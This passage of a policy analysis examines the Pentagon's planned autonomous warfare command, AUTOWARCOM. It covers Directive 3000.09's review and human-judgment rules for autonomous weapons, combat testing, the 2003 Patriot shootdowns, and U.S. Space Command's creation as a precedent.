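AUTOWARCOM is due to open on 1 October 2027, the first day of fiscal 2028. The Pentagon's budget request for that year is the first that could include money for the command, and the Pentagon must prepare most of it before the commander takes office. Congress often fails to pass the regular spending bills by 1 October and relies on a continuing resolution, a stopgap that usually holds programmes at the previous year's level and bars new ones. In fiscal 2025 the military spent the whole year under one for the first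 time in its history. Another stopgap in October 2027 could leave AUTOWARCOM without its own budget when it opens, and dependent on money from the services whose drone programmes it is supposed to direct.

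## Testing autonomous weapons and keeping human judgment over them

Some of the equipment that AUTOWARCOM is supposed to supply will be able to choose its own targets. Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012, contains the Pentagon's main rules for such weapons. The current public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies to every combatant command, so it would bind AUTOWARCOM. Hegseth was due to replace the directive by early September 2026 and apparently hasn't.

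### When a weapon counts as autonomous

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets by itself once activated, even if a supervisor can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected, such as a particular flotilla of enemy vessels rather than any vessel of a certain type.

Suppose the Navy's boats in the Gulf carry weapons, and an enemy jams their radio link. The Navy can buy a better radio or install software that lets the boats continue without the link. The boats remain semi-autonomous if they only finish an attack on the flotilla their crew selected. If they search an area for any vessel of a certain type, they are autonomous weapons, and the Navy needs approval from senior officials.

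| What the boat does | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks a flotilla that an operator selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Shoots at incoming drones to protect itself, while an operator can stop it | Autonomous, with an operator supervising | No |
| Searches an area and attacks any vessel of a certain type | Autonomous | Yes, before development and again before fielding |

The directive doesn't cover unarmed platforms, cyber tools or mines. It therefore doesn't apply to surveillance drones or supply vehicles, which could make up much of AUTOWARCOM's equipment.

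### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon must design both kinds of weapon so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) points out that the phrase has no clear definition. It doesn't require a person to approve every shot. A commander could exercise judgment by choosing the area, the time limit and the type of target before launch. The weapon must stay within those limits, and if it can't, it must end the engagement or request more input from the operator.

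This flexibility is useful, because a gun that shoots down missiles at sea needs less supervision than a drone hunting vehicles near a town. But it also makes violations of the rule hard to prove. In September 2025, 42 countries called for "meaningful human control", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. The United States, Britain and NATO each use their own wording. According to the site, the three versions are closely related, rest on the same laws of war and differ mostly in procedure and training.

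### The two reviews

An autonomous weapon that needs senior review must pass it twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

In the first review, the officials examine the design, the risk to people and objects that aren't targets, and the plans for testing. In the second, they check that the weapon worked as designed in tests under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures. The tests must also show that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Lawyers assess the weapon at both stages. If the Navy later makes a substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the operating environment,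 the weapon must go through both reviews again.

The testing rules apply whatever kind of contract the Pentagon uses, so a fast contract doesn't exempt a drone from them. But the deputy defense secretary can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need.

Outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2019 that it knew of no weapon that had gone through one, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). In January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons. The military may have built few weapons that needed review, or it may have reviewed some in secret.

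### The missing revision

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a broader order to speed up the use of artificial intelligence in national security. He gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, and required annual reviews after that. No new version appears to have been public by early December. Hegseth may have missed the deadline or issued a revision without releasing it, although the Pentagon did release the 2023 version.

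Trump's memorandum leaves room for looser or stricter rules. It requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". An operator who stopped a swarm of drones after its first mistaken attack would arguably meet that definition. The memorandum doesn't contain the phrase "human judgment" and puts more emphasis on the chain of command and commanders' accountability. Hegseth could keep the 2023 wording, though Trump has not told him to.

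A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, asked Hegseth how he would manage the risks of a rewrite that sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The six questions listed by the Office of Senator Gallego included how the new text would prevent friendly fire and whether an enemy might deliberately cause an accident with an autonomous weapon to make the United States lose access to allied bases and airspace.

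The Senate Armed Services Committee wanted to put the existing review into law, so that Hegseth could not drop it by rewriting his own directive. Liang reported that the committee's draft defense bill also specified what human judgment requires. Operators would need to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also collect reports of failures and near misses. The House committee's version covered many of the same subjects but left more to the Pentagon's discretion.

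### Should targeting software count as a weapon?

In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies proposed a larger change. They point out that the directive's definition depends on what a system does, yet people still apply it mainly to the drone or missile that strikes the target. Software can increasingly combine sensor feeds, assign targets and determine when to strike. They would therefore treat software that can do this without further human intervention as an autonomous weapon system in its own right.

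If a central program controls where 30 simple boats go, reviewers could examine one boat and correctly conclude that it never selects a target. They would have missed the program, which selects the targets.

Ukraine's experience suggests why commanders will want such software. According to CSIS, Ukraine uses around 400 types of drone, and a single small attack drone typically needs three to six people to hit a target. Ukraine's Delta system already gives its units a shared picture of the battlefield and keeps drones out of each other's way. If software did more of the work, the same number of people could run many more drones.

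The proposal is persuasive for software that acts alone, but less clear about software that recommends a target and waits for approval. The current directive treats such recommendations as semi-autonomous as long as an operator keeps the final decision, which is a common arrangement. US forces used the Maven Smart System, with Anthropic's Claude model inside it, to help find targets in the war with Iran, according to press reports cited by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. By contrast, the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* states that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier AI model within an autonomous weapon.

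The House committee's approach would cover more of this software. It would require the Pentagon to write guidelines for AI that recommends, or materially influences, decisions on the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Guidelines are weaker than a senior review, but a full review of every planning tool would probably overwhelm the three officials. In Just Security, Noah Tan also favoured tighter definitions over an overhaul of the directive.

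### The drone office's safety powers

On 29 June, during the 90-day period for the new directive, Hegseth gave several safety decisions to DRPM-UxS, the office that manages most drone programmes. Under the Department of War memo, the office's manager sets safety certification standards for the portfolio, decides when a system is ready for mass production, and oversees operational testing, in which troops try equipment in realistic conditions. The manager can also halt the fielding of any system, as far as the law allows.

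There are good reasons to give one office these powers. For example, if a battery catches fire in an Army drone, the manager can stop the Navy from buying the same battery. But the office must also deliver drones quickly, and Hegseth ordered the rest of the Pentagon to support it because "speed of execution is paramount". A manager who halts a faulty drone also delays the office's own deliveries. The pressure to move quickly has continued since June, and in November Hegseth reissued guidance meant to shorten the approval process for counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

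The memo gives the manager no power to waive the senior reviews under Directive 3000.09. But three of the reviewers, the under secretaries for research and acquisition and the Vice Chairman, sit on the office's executive board, and the deputy secretary, who can waive the reviews, chairs it. The under secretary for policy is the only reviewer not listed as a member, but must still coordinate policy on unmanned systems with the office. West, who now runs the office, therefore probably has a say in the new directive.

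The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation could provide an outside check, but the director approves test plans only for the most expensive weapons programmes and others specially chosen for oversight. Most of the cheap drones in West's portfolio would therefore have to be specially chosen to get this scrutiny. Liang reported that the administration also proposed cutting the test office's budget by two-thirds.

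West must prepare a plan by 28 January 2027, 120 days after his appointment, that includes criteria for moving drones into production. If the Pentagon publishes those criteria, they will be the first good evidence of how his office weighs safety against speed.

No public document settles whether AUTOWARCOM would inherit these powers. The June memo predates the plan for the command. In Vincent's account of the November memo, West and Strasiser mention acquisition and service-like authorities but not safety certification or the power to halt fielding. West runs both the office and the preparations for the command, so a transfer seems likely unless Hegseth decides otherwise.

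AUTOWARCOM would also need a new role under Directive 3000.09 if it developed its own weapons. The directive makes the services, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies responsible for designing and testing autonomous weapons and submitting them for review. Other combatant commanders only use the weapons, and must use them in line with their testing and approval. If AUTOWARCOM's commander did both jobs, the same officer could certify a type of autonomous boat, order thousands of them and send them into battle. That officer would hear quickly about failures but would also have strong reasons to approve a boat too early. Hegseth could reduce the risk by leaving certification, or at least the power to halt fielding, with someone outside the command.

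### Testing weapons in combat

Gabe Murphy's objection that AUTOWARCOM would use untested autonomous weapons in combat is about both safety and oversight. Hegseth wants some tests to happen in battle, where troops face changes in enemy jamming that a test range at home can't easily reproduce, but he has not proposed skipping tests altogether.

The Government Accountability Office has found problems that support parts of both arguments. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reported that the office found the department's test policies didn't fully follow good practice, which includes involving testers early, testing in repeated rounds and collecting user feedback. Hegseth's short cycles could help with all of these. But the office reported in October 2026 that military AI projects, including weapons, didn't always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines,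 according to Eisner's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

Murphy's objection is much stronger for weapons that select targets than for most of the other equipment AUTOWARCOM would handle. If a new radio fails in the Gulf, the Navy may lose a boat, but if new targeting software fails, the boat may attack a ferry or an American ship. Combat trials are also a poor way to find rare errors. If the software misidentified one vessel in every 1,000, a trial with 50 attacks would have about a 95 percent chance of showing no mistakes, and the unit might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the software was safe.

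The current directive leaves a possible loophole. An autonomous weapon needs its second review before fielding, which means operational use as opposed to "testing, exercises, or experiments". A trial in combat is both a test and operational use. The safer reading is that the review must come first, since the targets are real, but an office could call the trial an experiment and run it before the review. Hegseth could close the loophole by adding one sentence to the new text.

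Software that is updated often can still be tested. Under the directive, engineers must check that a change hasn't weakened critical safety features, and they should use automated tests and simulations where they can. The Navy could run thousands of simulated encounters before each weekly update to its boats.

Bondar and Mande recommend that the United States start experimenting with autonomy now, but in its own training and exercises. They argue that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems and learning from every engagement. But earlier in the paper, they write that no country has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, and that Russia's V2U has come closest. The United States may therefore have more time to test than their warning about Russia suggests.

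### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The operator had less than ten seconds to decide, according to ARI. A British military inquiry found that the classification criteria were too broad, that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and that Patriot crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system.

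The Army responded by keeping launchers on standby, so that a person would have to take a deliberate step before they fired. On 2 April a Patriot still shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The officer in charge had ordered the launchers to ready status, meaning only to prepare them, and the system fired automatically. ARI takes this account from a 2017 study by John Hawley, who had long worked on Patriot for the Army. Hawley concluded that the officer either didn't know the system would fire or forgot under pressure.

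Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations, probably contributed to the first accident. The second is more worrying for rule writers because the Army had already added a human step, and the person taking it misunderstood what it would do. Directive 3000.09 now addresses this problem directly by requiring clear displays and training on a weapon's limits. But a system like Patriot would probably still not need senior review, because the directive exempts supervised weapons that defend people against sudden attacks.

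Patriot is an imperfect comparison for new drones. It followed fixed rules that investigators could trace afterwards, while a system that learns from examples can fail in ways that even its designers can't explain. But the operator of a boat approaching another vessel usually has far more than ten seconds to decide.

### A five-second minimum

In April 2026 ARI proposed that Congress require giving a human at least five seconds to decide before any autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the requirement for a mission but would have to notify Congress, and defences against very fast attacks would be exempt.

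The number comes partly from a laboratory study of how long drivers of automated cars need to understand the road around them. People grasp very little in under three seconds and gain little more after about seven. Identifying a warship is a different task, so the study only weakly supports a precise legal limit.

The Patriot cases also fit the proposal badly. ARI argues that operators with ten seconds or less had no meaningful control, so it is hard to see how five seconds would be enough, though ARI describes the limit as a minimum condition and not a guarantee. Patriot would probably qualify for the exemption for fast defences anyway.

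If jamming cuts the radio link to the Navy's boats, no operator can use the five-second delay to intervene, and the boats would have to hold their fire unless a commander had waived the rule. ARI recognises that lost communications are both the best military reason for autonomy and the situation in which no human can step in. In a war with heavy jamming, Congress might learn more from the number of waivers than from the length of the delay.

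ARI's second proposal is probably more useful. Before winning a contract, a company would have to document what data its system was trained on, how it is known to fail and where the military should not use it. Maven's image recognition, for example, was trained on pictures of the Middle East and Afghanistan and was of little use in Ukraine until it was trained on pictures from there too. Software that recognises boats in the Gulf could have the same trouble with fishing fleets in the Pacific. West could require this documentation for most drones without waiting for Congress, since his office already sets their safety certification standards.

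## The 2019 creation of US Space Command and how far it is a precedent

If AUTOWARCOM opens on schedule, it will be the first new combatant command since U.S. Space Command in August 2019. Space Command is a good guide to how a president can create a command and how long a new headquarters may need before it works properly. It is a much weaker guide to the central feature of Hegseth's plan, combining buying equipment with operations, because Congress gave most of the job of buying Space Command's satellites to a new military service, the Space Force.

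The comparison with Space Command predates Hegseth's speech at Quantico. QOSHE's *The Pentagon is going all-in on autonomous warfare* (2026) is a copy of an April opinion article from The Hill by Paul Hayden Miller, a defence technology investor. Miller presented a command for autonomous warfare as a successor to the changes that produced Space Command and Cyber Command. He wrote that Congress has historically authorized such commands when the services' separate efforts left gaps or duplicated each other. This describes Special Operations Command fairly well, but not Space Command. In 2018 Congress asked for a smaller headquarters, and President Trump created a larger one on his own authority.

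### The first Space Command, 1985 to 2002

The United States had an earlier Space Command from September 1985 to October 2002, as Olay recounted in *Hegseth, senior leaders attend SPACECOM relocation ceremony* (2025). By 1985 the Air Force and the Navy each had its own space organisation. The joint command put their work under one four-star officer, who was responsible for military satellites and warning of missile attacks.

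The Pentagon closed the original Space Command after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Verge Today attributes the closure to a new focus on defending North America. Northern Command, which has that task, opened on 1 October 2002, the same day the Pentagon merged Space Command into Strategic Command, the headquarters for nuclear forces. The number of combatant commands therefore stayed at nine. Pentagon leaders probably wanted to avoid adding a tenth four-star headquarters, and closing Space Command seemed safe because no enemy was attacking American satellites.

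The satellites kept working after the merger, and Strategic Command took over the missions. But its commander was also responsible for nuclear deterrence, so no four-star officer worked only on joint space operations. This arrangement lasted almost 17 years, about as long as the first Space Command had existed.

### From a subordinate command to a full one

By 2018 Pentagon leaders had been arguing for about two years that space was no longer peaceful and that the military had to prepare to fight there, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Trump Orders Establishment of Unified Combatant U.S. Space Command*. China had shown the danger in 2007 by destroying one of its own satellites with a missile.

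Congress responded in the fiscal 2019 NDAA, which Trump signed on 13 August 2018. The law required the President to set up a Space Command as a sub-unified command under Strategic Command. Four days before the signing, Vice President Mike Pence had already announced the administration's plans for a full combatant command and a separate Space Force.

Trump ordered the full command on 18 December 2018, 127 days after he signed the law. He did so in a short memo to the defense secretary, published in the Federal Register as *Establishment of United States Space Command as a Unified Combatant Command* (2018). He relied on section 161 of Title 10, which he could also use to create AUTOWARCOM.

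Trump gave Space Command the general duties of any combatant command and all of Strategic Command's space duties. He also made it the "joint force provider" for space operations, which works out which units can meet other commanders' requests, and the "joint force trainer", which prepares units from different services to work together. Space Command therefore had some responsibility for preparing forces from the start, but none of these roles made it the main buyer of satellites. At the end of the *Memorandum on Establishment of United States Space Command*, Trump told the defense secretary to notify Congress and left the complete list of the command's powers to the next Unified Command Plan.

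For about a year, a statute required a subordinate space command while the Pentagon built a full combatant command. Congress resolved the conflict in December 2019 by repealing the requirement. This is strong evidence that a president can create a combatant command before lawmakers agree on its form.

AUTOWARCOM's status rose at a similar pace. Hegseth promised a sub-unified command on 29 April 2026 and announced a full one on 30 September, 154 days later. He may have changed his mind less than the two statements suggest. Miller wrote on 16 April, before Hegseth's testimony, that internal documents showed an intention to turn DAWG into a unified combatant command, but his article doesn't identify the documents, so the evidence is thin. If Miller was right, some officials wanted a full command before Hegseth mentioned the smaller one, much as Pence had announced a full Space Command before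 Trump signed the law requiring a subordinate one.

In 2018 Congress wrote into law a lower rank for Space Command than the President wanted, whereas in 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a full command for autonomous warfare before Hegseth did so publicly. AUTOWARCOM's supporters in Congress may still disagree with Hegseth about its powers, but at least some of them already agree that it should be a combatant command.

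### The opening on 29 August 2019

Trump nominated Air Force Gen. John Raymond to lead Space Command in March 2019, and the Senate confirmed him about three months later. The command opened with a White House ceremony on 29 August, 254 days after Trump's order. Defense Secretary Mark Esper signed the founding documents, and The Colorado Sun shows Raymond beside Esper, Trump and Pence at the ceremony.

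One reason for this speed is that much of the headquarters already existed. Strategic Command ran its space operations through the Joint Force Space Component Command, which Raymond also led. The Pentagon elevated that organisation into the new headquarters, according to *U.S. Space Command* (2025), a Government Accountability Office audit. Space Command opened with 287 people, mostly staff who already did this work. Its creation changed the rank of their headquarters and whom their commander reported to more than it changed their daily work.

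Trump had ordered a functional command, but the Pentagon also gave Space Command an area of responsibility when it opened, starting about 100 kilometres above sea level and extending outward. This is why official lists still differ on whether the command is functional or geographic.

### A separate service to buy the satellites

A White House fact sheet from the time of Trump's order said Space Command would employ forces from every branch of the military. Trump's *Space Policy Directive 4*, issued in February 2019, proposed a Space Force inside the Department of the Air Force. It also envisaged a separate Department of the Space Force, which would organise, train and equip the new branch, while Space Command would run joint operations. The Pentagon has never set up the separate department.

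Congress created the Space Force in the fiscal 2020 NDAA, which Trump signed on 20 December 2019, 113 days after Space Command opened. The new service took over Air Force Space Command, with about 16,000 military and civilian staff and the offices that bought most military satellites.

Raymond became the first head of the Space Force and kept his post at Space Command until August 2020, when Army Gen. James Dickinson replaced him there. For eight months, he was responsible for both buying space equipment and using it. This arrangement is the closest Space Command has come to Hegseth's idea for AUTOWARCOM. But the service and the command remained separate institutions with separate budgets, and Raymond held both jobs only while the Space Force was getting started.

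Space Command and the Space Force had very different jobs and budgets. The Pentagon requested $83.8 million for Space Command in fiscal 2020 and $249 million in fiscal 2021. That second year, it requested $15.4 billion for the Space Force, about 62 times as much. Space Command's budget paid for a headquarters, while the Space Force's paid for satellites, launches and most of the people who operate them. Hegseth wants AUTOWARCOM to control both kinds of spending.

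The division has also left other commanders dependent on the Space Force for specialists. In October 2026, seven years after Space Command opened, the service's leaders were still planning to assign more guardians (its members) to Central Command and other combatant commands (Harper, 2026, *Space Force aims to beef up guardian presence for Centcom*). The service's top officer told guardians that this meant supplying well-equipped forces "in the right quantities" to commanders on the front lines.

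Even as a separate service, the Space Force could not collect every space unit quickly. The Army and the Navy transferred their main satellite communications work to it only in 2022, more than two years after Congress created it. Those transfers involved a few hundred people and a few satellites. Drone units are much more widely scattered, and more of them belong to ordinary combat formations.

### Four years to full capability

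Space Command reached initial operational capability on 24 August 2021, almost two years after it opened. Its commander declared full operational capability on 15 December 2023, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2025). That was 4.3 years after the command opened, just under five years after Trump's order, and nearly two years earlier than the Pentagon had first projected.

Space Command's headquarters was still incomplete ten months after the declaration. In October 2024, the command had filled only 1,024 of its 1,379 authorized posts, or 74 percent, including 576 of 809 civilian posts. Yet a 2022 memo from the defense secretary's office had treated full capability as having met all the staffing, equipment and training requirements for the command's missions.

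Officials told GAO that civilians were hard to hire because nobody knew where the headquarters would be and because the government takes longer to hire civilians than to assign military personnel. About 380 contractors helped fill the gaps. They cost more, took knowledge with them when they left, and could not do some of the sensitive work reserved for government employees.

Space Command's buildings were also a problem. The command worked from four sites around Colorado Springs, two of them leased and three more than 40 years old. GAO's auditors saw whole floors where two people shared each cubicle by working different hours, and a secure trailer the command had obtained from an earlier deployment. Staff lost time travelling between the sites.

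Space Command used an Air Force computer network, so it could not always decide which of its data had priority or when the network would go down for maintenance. Officials said that other combatant commands either controlled their own networks or had special rights on a service's network. But being in Colorado Springs let Space Command use Northern Command's existing communications systems, which gave it backup links that would be expensive to build elsewhere.

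Space Command could do its job under these conditions, but its officials told GAO that the arrangement could not last. They wanted a permanent building, which the command still doesn't have.

### Colorado, Alabama and two presidents

The Air Force began looking for a headquarters site in December 2018, the month of Trump's order. It named Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado Springs as the provisional headquarters in January 2020. Two months later Esper made it restart the search for a permanent site with a more open competition. The Air Force wrote to the governors of all 50 states, received 66 nominations and scored 50 of them on 21 criteria. The mission counted for 40 of the 100 points, the site's capacity for 30, and the community and the Pentagon's costs for 15 each.

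Six locations reached the final stage. On 11 January 2021, nine days before Trump left office, senior officials discussed the choice at the White House. The Air Force then named Redstone Arsenal, an Army base in Huntsville, Alabama, as its preferred location. People involved later gave GAO different accounts of who had made the decision. One former official said it was the acting defense secretary, with Trump's agreement, while the Air Force's basing office said it was the Air Force secretary.

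GAO compared the selection with 21 of its recommended practices for weighing alternatives. The Air Force had followed seven fully or substantially, seven partly, and seven barely or not at all. For example, it had not tested whether different cost assumptions would change the result. These findings made the choice of Huntsville easier to attack, though they didn't show that it was wrong.

The Air Force spent more than a year reviewing its decision. A contractor calculated that moving to Huntsville would cost $426 million less over 15 years than staying in Colorado Springs, but that the command would reach full capability sooner in Colorado. The disagreement was largely about whether to save money or avoid disruption. Frank Kendall, the Air Force secretary under President Biden, thought that measures such as extra hiring and retention pay could reduce the disruption, while Space Command's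 leaders thought the risk was significant.

GAO also found weaknesses in the cost comparison, so the $426 million saving is uncertain. The Air Force had not included the cost of reducing the disruption, and Space Command's own estimates for items such as information technology were much higher than the Air Force's. The Air Force had also kept planning a building for 1,450 people, although Space Command had projected a need for 1,800.

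In April 2023 Dickinson told Kendall that the command expected to reach full capability that August, without a new building. A senior Air Force official called this unexpected, because planners had assumed the command needed a permanent headquarters first. The news strengthened the case for Colorado, since a move would now interrupt a command that was almost fully working. Air Force officials still recommended Huntsville in June, because the command would eventually need a single new site.

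Biden chose Colorado Springs for the headquarters on 31 July 2023, and the Pentagon gave readiness as the main reason. The White House refused to explain the decision further to GAO. Congress then barred spending on a new headquarters until the end of June 2024, while auditors reviewed the choice, and planning for the Colorado building stopped. Space Command had estimated that construction would cost $1.5 billion, excluding furniture and computers, and run from January 2029 to January 2034.

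Trump reversed Biden's decision on 2 September 2025. He named Colorado's mail-in voting system as a "big factor", and Colorado sued on 29 October. The Colorado Attorney General (2025) argues that Trump unconstitutionally punished the state for how it runs elections, and that the administration moved a major headquarters without the notices and reports federal law requires. Brown (2025) reported in *Colorado says relocation of Space Command to Alabama is ‘punishment’* that the state wants a federal judge to block the move.

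Alabama makes nearly the same accusation against Biden. Its *Brief of Alabama as Amicus Curiae* (2026) says that many people saw his 2023 decision as political retribution. Both states may be partly right. The Air Force's analysis supports Huntsville on cost and Colorado on continuity, so each president could choose for political reasons and still cite an official study.

In June 2026, the administration asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that Colorado has no veto over how the administration carries out federal law (Konieczny (2026), in *Trump Says Colo. Can't Stop US Space Command HQ Move*). Alabama's brief describes this as a partial motion to dismiss, so some of Colorado's claims could survive even if the administration wins it. Law360's *4 Colorado Cases To Watch For The Rest Of 2026* (2026) still listed the ruling as pending in July. Axios' *Colorado Springs splits with state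 in Space Command lawsuit* (2026) reported that the city's chamber of commerce opposed the lawsuit, partly because a long court fight could hurt the city's reputation with the Pentagon.

### The unfinished move

Meanwhile, the move has begun. In September 2026, more than 140 headquarters staff, about a tenth of the total, worked at Redstone Arsenal, according to the Department of War's *One Year In, U.S. Space Command Headquarters Relocation Moving Expeditiously* (2026). Some were already producing intelligence for operations. The command expected to have about 200 people there by the end of the year.

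Hegseth has ordered half of Space Command to be in Alabama by October 2028, according to a contract for managing the move. The Pentagon awarded the contract without competition because it feared that a delay would affect the mission (Axios' *SPACECOM contract adds timeline details* (2026)). The rest of the command is to follow by 2032. The joint operations centre, from which the command directs space operations, will stay in Colorado until the new building is ready (Defense One's *Intel ops are underway at Space Command’s nascent Alabama HQ* (2026)). Space Command will therefore have worked from temporary buildings for about 13 years.

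The costs are rising as construction approaches:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Secure computer systems for the move, fiscal 2026 | $147.5 million |
| Planning and design of the permanent building, fiscal 2026 | $57 million |
| Request for design, construction, computers and other relocation costs, fiscal 2027 | $951 million |
| Permanent building, estimate by Alabama congressman Dale Strong | More than $2 billion |

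The last two figures come from 256 Today's *Trump budget request advances Space Command’s permanent home at Redstone*, a local news report. The fiscal 2027 request alone is more than 11 times what the Pentagon requested for the entire command in fiscal 2020. Strong's estimate is higher than the $1.5 billion for the Colorado building, but the two are hard to compare because the Colorado figure dates from 2023 and covers only construction. Space Command officials told GAO that this figure had since grown, partly because of inflation.

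Space Command's staff should reach about 1,800 by 2032, more than six times the 287 it had when its headquarters opened. Part of that growth may come from counting more kinds of workers. In 2022, Dickinson asked for a building with room for 1,800 people, including contractors and representatives of other organisations, who are not counted in the 1,379 authorized posts.

### The two commands compared

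For AUTOWARCOM, the table uses the plan as it stood in early December 2026.

| | Space Command | AUTOWARCOM |
|---|---|---|
| Legal instrument | Trump's memo of 18 December 2018, under section 161 | No presidential order yet. Hegseth announced the plan on 30 September 2026 |
| Type of command | Ordered as functional, but opened with a region to defend | Functional, for unmanned systems in every region |
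| Forces inherited | Strategic Command's space headquarters and missions | Probably DAWG and the other drone offices. The Pentagon has not named any combat units |
| Who buys the equipment | Mainly the Air Force at first, then the Space Force | Hegseth wants the command to have its own buying powers |
| Days from subordinate plan to full command | 127 | 154 |
| Days from order to opening | 254 | 366, counted from Hegseth's announcement |
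| Days from opening to initial capability | 726 | 0, because the Pentagon wants both by 1 October 2027 |
| Years from opening to full capability | 4.3 | No published date |

Space Command opened 254 days after a presidential order. AUTOWARCOM has 366 days to open, but Trump hasn't signed an order for it. If he signs one on 20 January 2027, AUTOWARCOM will have the same 254 days from order to opening that Space Command had.

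The comparison also changes if the end point is initial capability, which Space Command reached 980 days after Trump's order. AUTOWARCOM is supposed to reach it within 366 days of Hegseth's speech, little more than a third of the time, and without an existing operational headquarters to promote. Either AUTOWARCOM will be much faster or, more likely, the Pentagon will use an easier definition of initial capability.

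If AUTOWARCOM then took as long as Space Command to go from opening to full capability, it would be fully capable in January 2032. This is more an illustration than a forecast, since one earlier case is weak evidence of how long a new command takes on average. It does suggest that the present administration, which ends in January 2029, will probably have left office before the command is complete.

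### A region and a kind of equipment

Space Command's responsibilities are fairly easy to distinguish from those of other commands. Central Command's ships use signals from navigation satellites, but its commander is not responsible for the orbits those satellites occupy. If an enemy attacks a satellite, Space Command is the obvious headquarters to respond.

AUTOWARCOM won't have a region like that. The Navy's boats in the Gulf are already part of Central Command's plans, and Southern Command has its own organisation for autonomous warfare, which SOUTHCOM (2026) announced in April. AUTOWARCOM would have to persuade both commands that a distant headquarters can improve equipment they are already using. Hegseth or his successor can settle individual disputes, but AUTOWARCOM has no boundary like the 100-kilometre line to prevent them.

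AUTOWARCOM would also inherit nearly the opposite of what Space Command did. Space Command opened with people who ran military operations every day, and it relied on others to buy their equipment. AUTOWARCOM could open with experienced buyers and engineers but few operators, which would make it strongest in the work that services normally do and weakest in the work that defines a combatant command. The component commands that the services have promised could correct this, but only if they contain trained units as well as staff.

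In 2019 Congress dealt with equipment by creating the Space Force, a service whose main interest was space. Doing the same for drones would be much harder. The Space Force could take over satellites without dismantling the Army or the Navy, whereas a drone service would need aircraft from the Air Force, boats from the Navy and small attack drones from infantry units. This gives Hegseth a reasonable argument for adding powers to a command instead. Staff on the Senate Armed Services Committee made a similar argument for their robotic command, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. They wanted a single four-star officer to acquire new systems quickly and help the rest of the military use them.

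Space Command's record can't show whether combining buying and operations in one command will work, because the command has hardly been responsible for major purchases. Special Operations Command, a combatant command that does buy equipment, is the better test. Space Command and the Space Force show only that a president can improve the command of operations first and leave Congress to reorganise the buying afterwards. Hegseth could do the same by opening AUTOWARCOM with modest powers in 2027, but it would not yet have the combination of buying and operations that he says makes it necessary.

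### What the Pentagon can learn from Space Command

Some of the more useful lessons are administrative. In April 2019, four months before Space Command opened, the Pentagon made the Air Force secretary responsible for its headquarters' administration and supplies. AUTOWARCOM will also need a military department to support its headquarters, but the Pentagon has not publicly chosen one. The choice could be awkward because the Army, Navy or Air Force would be supporting a command that wants to direct that department's drone purchases.

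AUTOWARCOM should also settle early who controls its network. An occasional outage was a nuisance for Space Command's staff, but a command that plans to send frequent software updates to drones around the world would suffer more if it had to wait for a military service to schedule those updates.

AUTOWARCOM doesn't need a new building by October 2027. Space Command reached full capability in borrowed and leased offices, so AUTOWARCOM could start where DAWG or DRPM-UxS already works. The Pentagon should still choose a permanent location before it hires many civilians, because engineers and contracting specialists can find work elsewhere, and some will refuse a job that may soon move to another state. Making AUTOWARCOM part of the contest that Hegseth has promised for a new military base would give members of Congress from the losing states a reason to question the result for years.

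Space Command's commander declared full capability when a large share of its posts were probably empty. GAO's later count of filled posts gave outsiders a better picture of the headquarters than the declaration did. For AUTOWARCOM, the equivalent figures would be the number of trained operators, the number of contracts it can sign itself and the time it takes to replace a jammed radio.

The Pentagon closed the first Space Command when another mission became more urgent, even though the command had not failed in a war. AUTOWARCOM could also be closed, even if drones become more important, because every service may eventually treat them as ordinary equipment and want to manage its own. The Senate committee's staff already expected such a handover to the services for their robotic command.

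## Why autonomy was given a combatant command of its own

Hegseth says he chose a command to make his changes last. "Lasting change must be anchored in military command structures," he told his audience at Quantico, according to i24NEWS's *Hegseth unveils drone command, deeper officer cuts* (2026). A four-star headquarters with its own staff and missions is much harder to remove than a portfolio manager whose powers the next defense secretary can cancel with a memo. A president can still close a combatant command, as happened to the first Space Command.

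Permanence would justify almost any headquarters, so the case for this one depends on complaints about how the military handles drones now. Supporters argue that drone programmes are scattered, that the services protect their established weapons, that equipment changes too slowly, and that the United States spends far too much to destroy cheap targets.

### Scattered programmes and protected weapons

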